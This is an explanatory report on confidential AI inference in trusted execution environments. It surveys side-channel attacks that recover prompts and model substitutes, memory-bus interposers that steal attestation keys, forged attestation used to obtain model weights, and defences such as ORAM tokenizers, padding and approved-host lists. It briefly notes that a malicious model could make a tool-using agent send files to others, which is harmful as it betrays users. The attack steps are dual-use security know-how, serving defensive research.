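| The gateway compiles its code at start-up and uses unmeasured stored files. | The evidence identifies the source code but not the exact program. |
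| The gateway runs an unpublished development version of its operating system, with remote login enabled. | Outsiders cannot rebuild and inspect it. |
| The gateway does not publish the nonce it sent to the router. | Outsiders cannot tell whether the router's evidence is fresh. |

Juraj considers the first two gaps the most serious for confidentiality. The third seems nearly as bad, because a check can't protect a prompt that is sent regardless of the result. He concludes that Venice cannot read the prompts, but that Phala could if someone had installed a login key or the GPU software kept logs.

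The gateway also resembles the logging server from the start of this section. Bednar found that the gateway's measured settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose parts of failed requests. The attestation was correct, so a user who checked only for a valid signature would have missed the problem.

He leaves the model's identity off his list, on the grounds that a substitute model gives worse answers but does not leak what the user typed. That is reasonable for a simple chat, but it may not hold for an agent that can use tools, since a malicious model could make the agent send files to someone else.

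One person did the audit over a few days, with AI models helping to check the results, so some details may be wrong. But *Is private inference real yet?* had reported a similar problem three months earlier at RedPill, another inference service. A whole group of models under Phala's name ran there on development images that let the operator log in. Switching to the production image would have removed this access.

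### Gateways that forward the request

Venice's gateway checked the next machine, but other requests may go to a provider that has no TEE. According to Phala's documentation, its gateway does not require attestation by default, so an unattested provider may answer a request unless the client adds a setting that demands an attested one. Juraj found, however, that Venice rejected the option that would have made its gateway refuse to forward a request after a failed check.

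*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) addresses the gateway's choice of provider. The paper's gateway runs inside a TEE, and the client sends it a contract with each request. The contract lists the providers that may answer first, the ones that may take over after certain failures, the maximum number of attempts and the agreed prices. The gateway also has its own policy and may use only routes that both the contract and the policy allow.

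A contract may require provider A and allow provider B only if A times out. The gateway breaks this contract if it goes straight to B, or if it switches to B after an error that the contract does not mention. When the answer is complete, the gateway signs a record of the route, the charge and a hash of the answer. The client checks this record against the contract.

In a controlled test with one request at a time, the checks added only 0.442 milliseconds of delay at the 95th percentile. Wang and Tian also completed 30 live requests on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, but each request had only one permitted route, so the live test did not cover switching to a second provider.

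The gateway's record can show that a prompt went to the agreed provider, but the provider is outside the protected system and can still read and store the prompt. The charge also depends on the provider's own token count. Users can control who sees their prompts, which is useful if they trust one provider more than another. An attested gateway does not protect the model's weights, because they are on the provider's machines. A model owner who wants to hide the weights from the provider has to attest those machines directly.

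## What can a host learn by watching a protected endpoint?

Even when every machine that handles a request runs approved software in a TEE, the host can observe a good deal. It holds the encrypted memory, decides which physical memory each virtual machine gets, shares the processor's caches with the TEE, and carries every message in and out. Leaks through this kind of access are called side channels. They don't change the measured software, so the attestation report stays valid.

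In some of the attacks below, the host does slightly more than watch, because it also moves or blocks pages of memory. Hosts need to do this for ordinary memory management, but a strictly honest-but-curious host would not do it to spy. The owner would find it hard to tell spying from ordinary use, since the TEE keeps working normally.

| What the host watches | What it can expose | Evidence so far |
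|---|---|---|
| Encrypted memory of the CPU | Weights and prompts | Working substitutes for small classifiers; partial information about prompts to language models |
| Which addresses the software reads | Mainly prompts and answers | Near-complete prompts recovered on Intel TDX |
| Message sizes and timing | Usage, with hints about prompts and answers | Length alone greatly narrows a list of known prompts |
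| Readable answers, if encryption ends at the host | The model's abilities, but not its weights | Copying through answers already happens from outside |

### Repeated patterns in encrypted memory

AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the formula for a value v stored at address a:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, where m = T(a).

T turns the address into a mask m, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, P is encryption with a secret key, and c is the result in memory. The formula contains no random number or counter, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. Chip designers accept it because a counter for every block would use extra memory and slow each access.

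Suppose a program writes four values in turn to one address, and the host sees the ciphertexts 9f, 9f, c1 and 9f. The host cannot decrypt them, but it can tell that the first, second and fourth values are equal. If it also knows that this program usually writes zeros there, 9f is probably the ciphertext for zero.

Earlier researchers used such repetitions to recover cryptographic keys, whose bits directly determine what the program writes. Weights are harder to recover because the software loads them before it starts work and then only reads them, so the repetitions come from intermediate results. These results are decimal numbers, which rarely match exactly, but many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The positions of the zeros depend on both the input and the weights, so they reveal some indirect information about the weights.

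HyperTheft exploits this information in four steps:

1. The attacker trains small networks of its own on data of the same general kind as the victim's, such as other chest X-rays. Each network learns to tell two classes apart.
2. It runs these networks and records a 1 each time a write leaves the ciphertext at an address unchanged, and a 0 each time the ciphertext changes.
3. It trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork receives one recording and has to produce weights that perform the task behind it.
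4. It records the victim's model at work and gives the recording to the hypernetwork.

The attacker does not need to query the victim or know its architecture. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours on one consumer GPU. The attack produces a substitute that does roughly the same job, often with a simpler architecture, so its weights are not the victim's. Yuan and colleagues aimed for a substitute rather than the exact weights because the recordings are incomplete, and a network can fail if even a few of its millions of weights are wrong.

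| Victim's task | Substitute | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes of digits, X-rays or photographs | One network | 77–97% |
| Ten classes of photographs | One shallow network per class | 68–73% |
| The same | One deeper network per class | 76–83% |
| The same | 21 shallow networks per class, voting | 91–94% |

The victim models themselves scored between 90 and 98 per cent. They were mostly image classifiers, such as ResNet, plus a small model that predicted share prices. For the vision transformer, the tested model most similar to a language model, the attack recovered only the attention layers and assumed all the other layers were public.

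The recordings are another weak point. The tool for tracing individual writes did not work with AMD's current firmware, so Yuan and colleagues simulated it for the models that fitted entirely into a TEE. They report that the attack still worked when the recording missed 63 of every 64 writes. But *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counts HyperTheft among attacks with no end-to-end implementation, because it assumes the attacker can separate the model's writes from the machine's other writes.

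HyperTheft provides little evidence that a host could steal a large language model this way. It handles ten classes by producing a separate substitute for each. A language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step, so the same approach would need that many substitutes, each able to read text about as well as the original. On a GPU endpoint, the weights are also in the GPU's memory, where the host's software cannot read even the ciphertext.

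Prompts look easier to attack. *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same write patterns to recover the inputs to protected networks. In Relocate-Vote, the host does not need to observe writes. It moves many of the virtual machine's pages, one after another, to the same physical location, where equal values produce equal ciphertexts. The most frequent ciphertext for each block probably encrypts zero, so the host can map the zeros on every page. Yan and colleagues used such maps to extract information about the tokens that a language model with ReLU was processing. The attacker must first study the same serving software on its own machine. *Heracles* (2025) also exploits page moves on SEV-SNP, but more actively, with the host getting chosen values encrypted and comparing the results.

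Later hardware mostly closes this channel to the host's software. A host that tries to read a TDX machine's private memory gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. AMD introduced an equivalent called ciphertext hiding in September 2023, but Yan and colleagues report that it needs a fifth-generation EPYC processor, suitable memory, a provider that enables it, and a customer that requests it when the virtual machine starts. At the time of their 2025 paper, hosts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google could still read the ciphertext of SEV-SNP machines. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026), a security bulletin, points to ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 processors as the answer to this leak. A model owner who uses AMD hardware should therefore make ciphertext hiding a condition of key release. Ciphertext hiding does not stop someone with physical access from reading the memory wires directly.

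### Looking up a word can reveal it

Hiding the contents of memory does not hide which addresses a program uses. Most of a neural network leaks little this way, because it multiplies the same matrices in the same order whatever their values. Some parts leak more, and *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports an attack on Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE, that used such a leak to recover first-layer weights with an average error below 1 per cent.

 

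*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) exploits memory accesses that occur while the network computes its activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers. The evidence covers one layer and doesn't show that a host could rebuild a deep model.

The tokenizer is much more exposed. This program splits a prompt into tokens and converts them to numbers before the model sees them, and it normally runs on the CPU. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, show how its table lookups reveal the text, using the input "_BPE", where the underscore stands for a space:

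1. The tokenizer looks up the single characters "_", "B", "P" and "E" in its vocabulary table.
2. It looks up each neighbouring pair, "_B", "BP" and "PE", in a second table that ranks possible merges.
3. It merges the highest-ranked pair, here "_B", and looks up the pairs that now exist. One of them joins "_B" to "P", so an observer can tell which merge took place.
4. It continues until no pair can merge, which leaves the tokens "_B" and "PE".

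The tables are public and stay in the same place in memory while the server runs. A host that has worked out which address belongs to which entry can therefore replay the procedure and read the prompt.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host can track which memory pages a virtual machine uses on Intel TDX. The host blocks the machine's access to selected pages. When the machine touches a blocked page, it stops and the host learns which page it was. The host then unblocks that page and lets the machine continue. This locates each access to within 4,096 bytes.

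The host can narrow down the virtual machine's memory accesses to 64 bytes by trying to read the protected memory. TDX returns only meaningless data, but the read takes a different amount of time if the virtual machine has recently used that address. From a single trace, the attack reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5 per cent similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3. The test machines ran at fixed speeds and each virtual machine had only one virtual processor, so prompts would probably be harder to recover on a busy server.

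Answers can leak in the same way when the software converts tokens back into text. Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues recovered answers from cache activity during this step, according to a summary of *Detokenization Leaks*, though their targets were models running locally. Other attacks watch the model look up each token's list of numbers in the embedding table. Adiletta and Sunar (2025) leaked tokens this way through the CPU cache in *Spill The Beans*. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes two difficulties: other activity on the machine causes missing or wrong words, and the model processes input tokens in parallel, which scrambles their order. If the embedding table is in a protected GPU's memory, the host cannot watch these lookups.

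Neither chip maker treats such attacks as a failure of its product. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a notice responding to the research, software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance. AMD's document of the same name places the same techniques outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. The defence is therefore up to whoever writes the serving software. Attestation still helps because a user can check that the approved image contains a protected tokenizer.

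### How OTRO hides the lookup

The standard defence is oblivious RAM (ORAM), a way of storing data so that the sequence of addresses reveals nothing about which entries the program needed. OTRO builds on an old version called square-root ORAM. It secretly shuffles the table's N entries together with some dummy entries, and keeps a small protected store called a stash. The first time the tokenizer needs an entry, OTRO reads it from its shuffled position and puts a copy in the stash. If the tokenizer needs the same entry again, OTRO uses the copy and reads an unused dummy from the table. It scans the whole stash on every lookup, so the host cannot tell which case occurred. The host sees a series of random-looking positions, none of them repeated.

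When the dummies run out, the software has to reshuffle the table. In the classic design this happens after √N lookups, and it makes the tokenizer about 114 times slower. Tree-based oblivious RAM avoids the reshuffle but still made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower in tests by Lee and colleagues, and users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first token. Hornetz and colleagues had described the overhead of their tree-based defence as acceptable, but Lee and colleagues put it at 53 to 369 times and consider it impractical.

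OTRO avoids most of this delay because a tokenizer never changes its tables. It can therefore keep many copies, each shuffled differently, and reshuffle a used copy in the background while another serves requests. It also enlarges the stash. For Llama-3.1-8B, one copy serves 16,000 lookups before it needs reshuffling. At about 15.5 lookups per token, one copy covers roughly 1,030 tokens, and all 29 copies cover about 30,000. OTRO also splits long prompts into chunks, so that the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next.

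Lee and colleagues measured the cost on an Intel TDX machine with an H100:

| Measure | Cost compared with an unprotected tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, 2,000-word prompt | 1.8–2.1 times as long for three of the models |
| The same, 100,000-word prompt | 2.4–4.1% shorter for the same three models |
| The same, Gemma-3-4B, prompts above 16,000 words | 1.4–1.9 times as long |
| Requests per second at full load, Llama-3.1-8B | Up to about 2% fewer |
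| Extra memory for the tokenizer | 1.2–2.4 GB, plus more during reshuffles |

The protected system can be faster on long prompts, presumably because the unprotected one tokenizes the whole prompt before the GPU starts. Short prompts take about twice as long, but the total wait at 2,000 words was only around 260 milliseconds. Gemma-3-4B does badly because it processes prompts faster than the CPU can reshuffle copies. For answers, OTRO uses a tree-based table, which adds little delay because the model produces only one token every few tens of milliseconds.

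OTRO protects the table lookups but leaves some smaller traces, such as the timing of individual instructions. The number of lookups also reveals something about the text, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to round the number up. The host can then learn mainly the prompt's length.

### What message sizes and timing give away

The host can see a prompt's length without attacking memory, because it carries the encrypted message. To measure how much this reveals, Lee and colleagues took 20,000 real prompts and assumed that the host had the full list and was trying to identify which one a user had sent. Identifying one of 20,000 equally likely prompts takes log₂ 20,000 = 14.29 bits of information. The length in bytes supplied 8.75 bits on average, leaving 5.54 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about 47 equally likely prompts. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, less than 1.1 bits remained,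 equivalent to about two candidates.

Without rounding, the number of lookups revealed another 3.94 bits and left about three candidates on average. Rounding reduced that to 0.01 bits but added up to 91.5 milliseconds of dummy lookups per request.

These figures exaggerate the danger for most users, whose prompts are not on any list. A host can't reconstruct an unfamiliar letter from its length, but it may recognise a standard form, a widely used system prompt or a document it already has. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping requests by length. If the user's software pads every prompt to the next multiple of 1,000 bytes, for example, the host sees the same length for prompts of 320 and 870 bytes.

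Streamed answers expose more than their total length. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, and ordinary encryption lengthens each message by a fixed amount. Suppose that every word is one token, including any space before it, that each message carries 100 extra bytes, and that the answer is "The biopsy was negative". The host sees messages of 103, 107, 104 and 109 bytes, and can subtract 100 from each to work out the word lengths. It still cannot tell whether the last word was "negative" or "positive", because both have eight letters.

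The word lengths in one answer rarely determine its exact text, but a long sequence of them narrows the possibilities. A host could also send test questions on various topics, record the sizes and timing of the answers, and train a classifier to recognise those topics in other users' traffic. This would reveal what a user was discussing, but not the full text or the model's weights.

Padding each token to a fixed size hides word lengths. If each token is sent in its own message with 100 extra bytes, a 500-token answer averaging about four bytes per token takes about 52,000 bytes. Padding every token to 32 bytes raises that by 27 per cent to 66,000, which is a small amount of data for a text service. Sending several tokens together also hides individual lengths, but the text arrives less smoothly. Neither method hides the total length of the answer or when the user asked. To hide those, the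 service would need dummy messages or a fixed sending schedule.

Lee and colleagues pad every entry in OTRO's answer table to the length of the longest string, so that memory traffic does not reveal the length of a token. The server's network messages need padding too, because differences in their size would reveal the same lengths.

Response times can also leak prompts through the server's cache. When two prompts begin with the same text, a server can reuse the keys and values it has cached for that part and answer sooner. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how an attacker can test guesses by sending a possible beginning and measuring the delay. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same beginning, so the attacker adds another token and tries again. Repeated trials make the measurement more reliable, but the attacker's own requests also enter the cache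 and may push out the victim's.

Anyone with an ordinary customer account can do this, including the host. System prompts are especially vulnerable because every request to an application begins with the same one. Giving each customer a separate cache would stop one customer from testing another's prompts, but it would make the server somewhat slower because customers could no longer share cached work.

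### Imitating a model from its answers

If users' encryption ends at the host's gateway instead of inside the TEE, the host can collect complete pairs of prompts and answers and use them for distillation. The host can do this even if nothing leaks from the TEE and the owner's weights stay secret.

Yuan and colleagues use two measures that help to separate imitation from recovery of the weights. *Functionality* is how well the substitute does the task, and *fidelity* is how often it gives the same answer as the victim model, including the same mistakes. A host with the actual weights can reproduce the victim's output on every input, apart from small differences in arithmetic, and can fine-tune the model directly. A substitute may do the task as well as the victim but behave differently on inputs outside its training data. By this standard, HyperTheft is closer to imitation, even though it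 starts from traces of the weights, because its best substitutes for a ten-class model agreed with the victim on 93 to 95 per cent of inputs.

In these experiments, the protected classifiers returned only a class name, without confidence scores. To match the victim model's accuracy from such answers alone, an attacker needed at least 80 per cent as many queries as the victim had training examples. Starting from the weights that HyperTheft generated reduced this to about 15 per cent. A leak too incomplete to give the host a perfect copy can therefore still greatly reduce the number of queries needed to imitate the model.

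Language models reveal more per answer than classifiers do. A label from a set of ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of information, while a 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to 500 × 16.6 = 8,300 bits. Real text is far more predictable than this upper limit assumes, but each answer still provides a sequence of token choices for training the substitute model. The six firms that US agencies accused of large-scale distillation in September 2026 would have had only such answers to work with.

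A host that can read the traffic collects the model's answers without paying for them or being noticed, but its customers choose the questions. If they mostly ask about insurance claims, a substitute model trained on the answers will learn to handle insurance claims and may be poor at chemistry. That could be good enough for a host that wants to sell a cheaper service to the same customers.

Attestation does not address imitation. It can confirm that the approved software is running, but that software is supposed to give out answers. Encrypting prompts and answers between the user and the TEE removes the host's free supply of answers, so the host has to buy them like any other customer. The model owner can look for accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk, but if only the TEE can read the conversations, any check that depends on their content has to run inside the TEE.

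## What can a host do with physical access to the machine?

Chip makers design TEEs to withstand hostile software on the same machine, but the host of an endpoint also has physical access. Its staff can open the case and fit an extra part between the processor and the memory. When a proprietary model runs in a customer's data centre, these staff work for the organisation that the model owner wants to keep out. In a rented cloud, they work for the cloud company. When a router passes requests to outside machines, their identities may be unknown.

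Until recently, physical attacks looked too expensive to worry about. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who taps the wires between processor and memory can see which addresses a protected program uses. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster*, a summary of their own later attack, that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around 170,000 dollars. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers disclosed three attacks that cost between 50 euros and 1,000 dollars.

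### Three attacks on the memory bus

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Affected TEEs | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
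| Access | Motherboard, plus privileged software | Memory bus | Memory bus, plus control of the operating system's kernel |
| What the interposer does | Redirects memory accesses | Only reads | Only reads |
| Result | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; SEV-SNP's protection compromised | SGX attestation key | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

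TEE.fail matters most for current endpoints because it works on TDX and on recent servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The attack requires control of the kernel, which a host already has because it installs the kernel. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, compared with under 45 for WireTap. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report of a "three-minute attack", and either time would fit into a maintenance visit.

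Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose status was "UpToDate", so even a model owner who refused every outdated platform would have accepted those machines. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even with ciphertext hiding switched on. If an endpoint's TLS key leaked this way, the host could probably impersonate the endpoint and read new prompts.

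None of these attacks produced a copy of a language model's weights. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit repetition in deterministic encryption to match ciphertexts with known values. This method suits data with few possible values, but a 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, so it has up to 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to list. Battering RAM can return readable data, but it gained full read and write access only to SGX memory, and large models usually run in confidential virtual machines.

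Battering RAM defeated a countermeasure against an earlier attack, BadRAM. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes how that attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation for about 10 dollars by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Chip makers responded with a check for such duplicates at start-up. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that check and starts redirecting addresses afterwards (The Hacker News, 2025).

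### What a stolen attestation key is worth

A host with a stolen attestation key can get the weights more easily than by reading them from memory. In the earlier example of key release, the host can use an ordinary server to request the data key. It writes a report containing every value the policy requires and its own public key, then signs the report with the stolen key. The certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer, so the report passes verification. The key service encrypts the data key to the host's public key, and the host decrypts the 140 GB file on a machine with no protection.

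Binding the report to the connection does not help, since the host can write any connection's fingerprint into the report, and the owner's log shows a normal release.

The TEE.fail team signed a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at Intel's highest trust level. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data confidential, and received the seed from which the network derives its keys. A model owner's key service similarly releases a secret after checking a report.

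The stolen key does not have to come from the machine that is supposed to run the model. A host could buy one suitable server, attack it in a workshop and use its key to answer attestation requests for other machines. If a policy accepts any genuine TDX processor, its security therefore depends on the least protected processor anywhere whose key is still valid.

### The GPU's report does not close the gap

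Chuang and colleagues also tested dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX virtual machines. Because they had broken TDX attestation, they could present NVIDIA attestation evidence from a different computer as if it were their own. Two applications, a tool for hosting code notebooks and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

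This attack used genuine GPU evidence from another machine, without extracting the GPU's secret key or forging NVIDIA's signature. A host that can forge the CPU's report can claim to be running the software that would normally detect that the evidence came from elsewhere. The owner may then release the weights to a server whose GPUs are in ordinary mode, or which has no GPUs.

### Is such a host still honest but curious?

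If a protocol specifies only the messages between the parties, an honest-but-curious host can use an interposer to record encrypted memory traffic without breaking the protocol. That traffic then becomes part of the host's view. The simulator can no longer imitate this view by encrypting zeros, because the real traffic repeats wherever the data repeats.

TEE.fail is hard to fit within the honest-but-curious model because the researchers changed the kernel to steer the data they wanted onto the wires they could watch. The model being served would still answer every request correctly. But a host that signs a false attestation report lies about what is running, which makes it malicious in the cryptographer's sense. The host can steal the attestation key while looking honest, and only has to deviate from the protocol when it uses the key.

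A host with physical access seems closest to Aumann and Lindell's covert party, which cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard, and warns that the attack leaves no trace. If so, the host has little reason to fear detection once the attack device is removed, though people who helped install it may still talk.

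### What the chip makers promise

Most confidential-computing products exclude both the reading and the forgery from their threat models. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption is meant to stop passive physical attacks, such as reading the contents of memory chips offline, but that manufacturers exclude devices on a live memory bus. The paper classes all such devices as active tampering. Intel calls WireTap's interposer passive because it only reads, but excludes it too.

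Intel says its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or the replay of old data. It says it published this limit in 2021, and it did not plan to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. It kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD also plans no mitigations for the Battering RAM method (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Wombatech (2025) reports that NVIDIA excludes physical attacks as well, which fits the earlier white paper's exception for "sophisticated" ones, although that word is a stretch for a 1,000-dollar device that hobbyists can build.

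TEE makers can fairly reply that they documented the limits of their protection against physical attacks, and that others promised more. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that admitted any machine with a valid attestation report, regardless of its location. But the Confidential Computing Consortium's industry definition lists the infrastructure's owner among the parties a TEE should keep out. The products come close to meeting that definition only if the owner doesn't physically tamper with the hardware.

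Vendors sometimes fix flaws that fall outside their threat model, as AMD did in December 2025 when it released firmware updates for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The memory encryption engine is harder to fix because it is part of the chip, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change it.

### Memory encryption that would resist

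Encryption would remove the cause of these attacks if it produced a different ciphertext each time the processor wrote the same value, detected any change to the data, and detected old data that an attacker put back. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack because its encryption varied with every write. But it supported only 512 MB of protected memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, compared with 1 TB for the server version. The example model's 140 GB of weights would need more than 250 times the 512 MB limit.

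Intel's fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 have an integrity mode that can help against redirected addresses. The mode detects only changes, so it does not protect against TEE.fail, which uses a device that only reads.

De Meulemeester and Wilke list stronger cryptography and highly integrated memory as the fundamental remedies. They add that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned stronger cryptography and that integrating memory limits its size. Integrated memory protects data only if nobody can probe inside the chip's package, an assumption the H100 already depends on for the weights in its own memory.

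No such change to server processors is close. *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, calls it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes this year. According to The Hacker News, *TEE.fail* also recommends software countermeasures but warns that they would probably be expensive. The Hacker News added that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

### Guarded buildings

For now, the main defence is to keep interposers away from the machines. Ritual's engineer writes in the review that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control, and that Amazon's and Microsoft's are comparable. An outsider would struggle to bring in a device, fit it to a running server and leave with the data, and an insider would need several colleagues to ignore the tampering.

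This defence assumes that the guards are not working for the attacker. That holds when the attacker is an intruder, another customer or a single dishonest technician. If the host's management orders the attack, the guards will protect it from interruption. Rezabek and colleagues accept this and treat the cloud company as a trusted third party, because they argue it would lose far more from exposure than it could gain from an attack. That may well be true of a large cloud company, but it is much less clear for a small inference provider holding a leading laboratory's weights. In a customer's own data centre, the model's owner has to rely on the customer's guards to protect the weights from the customer.

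Governments are another exception, because reputation offers little protection when the law forbids disclosure. The review points out that a cloud company could receive a US national security letter, a demand for records with a gag order attached, without its customers finding out. These letters are weak evidence for physical attacks, since a demand for records does not go as far as an order to fit a device to a server.

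The review quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties, and that the purpose of confidential computing is to make the forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

### Approved hosts only

A model owner can release the key only to machines on a list of known processors. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks require further permission before trusting a node. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response already had such controls or added them.

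A list of approved processors protects against attestation keys stolen from other processors. Each processor has its own identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the attestation key to it, so a report signed with a key from an unlisted processor carries an identifier that isn't on the list. A report signed with a key stolen from a listed processor still passes, so the defence assumes that nobody has tampered with any listed machine, including before delivery.

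Restricting the weights to a list of approved hosts also protects them less as the list grows. Suppose each host has an independent 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights. With 20 hosts, the chance that at least one steals them is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Adding hosts helps a service that only has to give correct answers, since an honest host can expose a false result, but it doesn't help keep the weights secret, because one dishonest host is enough to leak them.

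### Proof of who holds the machine

Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the processor but not the building. Several schemes add a signed statement about who operates the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What it assumes or requires |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | The cloud company, through a key it obtains from AMD | A cloud company registered with AMD; SEV-SNP only |
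| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The platform's owner | The owner signs honestly and guards the machine; SGX and TDX only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that signs its processors' identifiers | The same, but on all major TEEs |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip or its virtual equivalent | The company issues that chip's certificate and guards the building |
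| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that verify machines and vote on a shared list | Honest witnesses, and machines that stay where they were |

Data Center Execution Assurance, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, prevents attackers from combining genuine evidence from different machines, and its formal proof covers a host whose software is malicious. *TEE Anchor* objects that the design's extra security chip introduces weaknesses of its own and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to answer, compared with under 10 for TEE Anchor's own operations. The extra weaknesses are the better objection, because the delay hardly matters for releasing weights, which happens once when a server starts.

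These schemes are at different stages. The review found that Microsoft's Azure already signs such a statement but that Google's confidential virtual machines lacked one. The reviewer could therefore have run Google's published firmware in a basement and obtained identical evidence. Intel's scheme is still in development, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard dated July 2026, sets out its format. The Proof of Cloud Alliance relied on human witnesses and had not yet started its planned continuous monitoring.

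Most of what is called "proof of location" is a signature on a processor's identifier, which shows who vouches for the machine, not where it is. The signature's value depends on whom the model owner suspects. If an inference provider rents its servers from Microsoft, Microsoft's signature gives the model owner some assurance that the provider cannot physically open them, but no assurance against Microsoft itself. If a customer signs for its own server, the signature shows only that the suspected party has the machine.

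### Faster revocation

The usual way to revoke a leaked attestation key is to report it to the manufacturer and wait for an updated revocation list. With TEE Anchor, the organisation that vouched for the machine can itself withdraw the machine's certificate, and checking the organisation's list added no more than a millisecond in tests. Intel's scheme also lets an operator reset a machine to give it a new identifier, which makes statements about the old identifier useless.

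Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft, and a host that stole its own machine's key has no reason to report it. Like removing an old hash from the policy, revocation cannot protect weights already released. It can protect the next model and the prompts of users who have not yet connected.

### Stealing keys without opening the case

Two attacks published in 2026 obtained similar results with software alone. Fabricked targets the way AMD's processors set up their internal connections at start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that it gives a malicious host full access to the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines and lets the host forge attestation reports. Its developers report success in every attempt. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor.

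Guards and signed statements of ownership offer no defence here, because the host's software is already on the approved machine. AMD cannot dismiss these attacks as physical. A manufacturer can often correct faulty firmware, but the Milan attack reads the seed from fuses, which a chip normally cannot rewrite. An update might stop further thefts, but anyone who already has the seed could presumably keep deriving valid attestation keys, including keys for the updated firmware. A model owner who suspects this would have to stop accepting that processor.

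## Who uses attested endpoints, and what do they claim?

Several companies already sell attested endpoints, or the means to build them, despite these attacks. They often promise privacy without specifying who the data is hidden from. Channel Post MEA's *OPAQUE Acquires Cryptographic AI Technology from TII*, for example, repeats a claim that the software company ServiceNow uses the confidential-computing vendor OPAQUE to offer AI to its customers "without exposing their data". That could mean hiding the data from the cloud provider, ServiceNow, or the model's developer.

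| Secret | Kept from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts and answers | The host | NEAR AI's endpoints for public models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Users' prompts and answers | The host and the company that supplies the model | Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, WhatsApp's Private Processing, Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
| Weights | The customer or cloud company that runs the model | NVIDIA's design for proprietary models, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest |

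Users who want to hide their prompts from the model company as well as the host also need the kind of software audit that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, because the model company's own software usually handles the prompts. Users of a public model rarely need to hide prompts from its developer, because the developer usually has no part in the service.

Most services now sold as confidential inference seem to protect users' data. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, contrasts his company's new standard with "today's Confidential AI", which he says protects customers from the model. He has a product to sell and gives no figures, but the services in the table fit his description. OPAQUE (2026) also credits Apple with settling the argument for verifiable privacy in consumer AI, and Apple's service protects users' data too.

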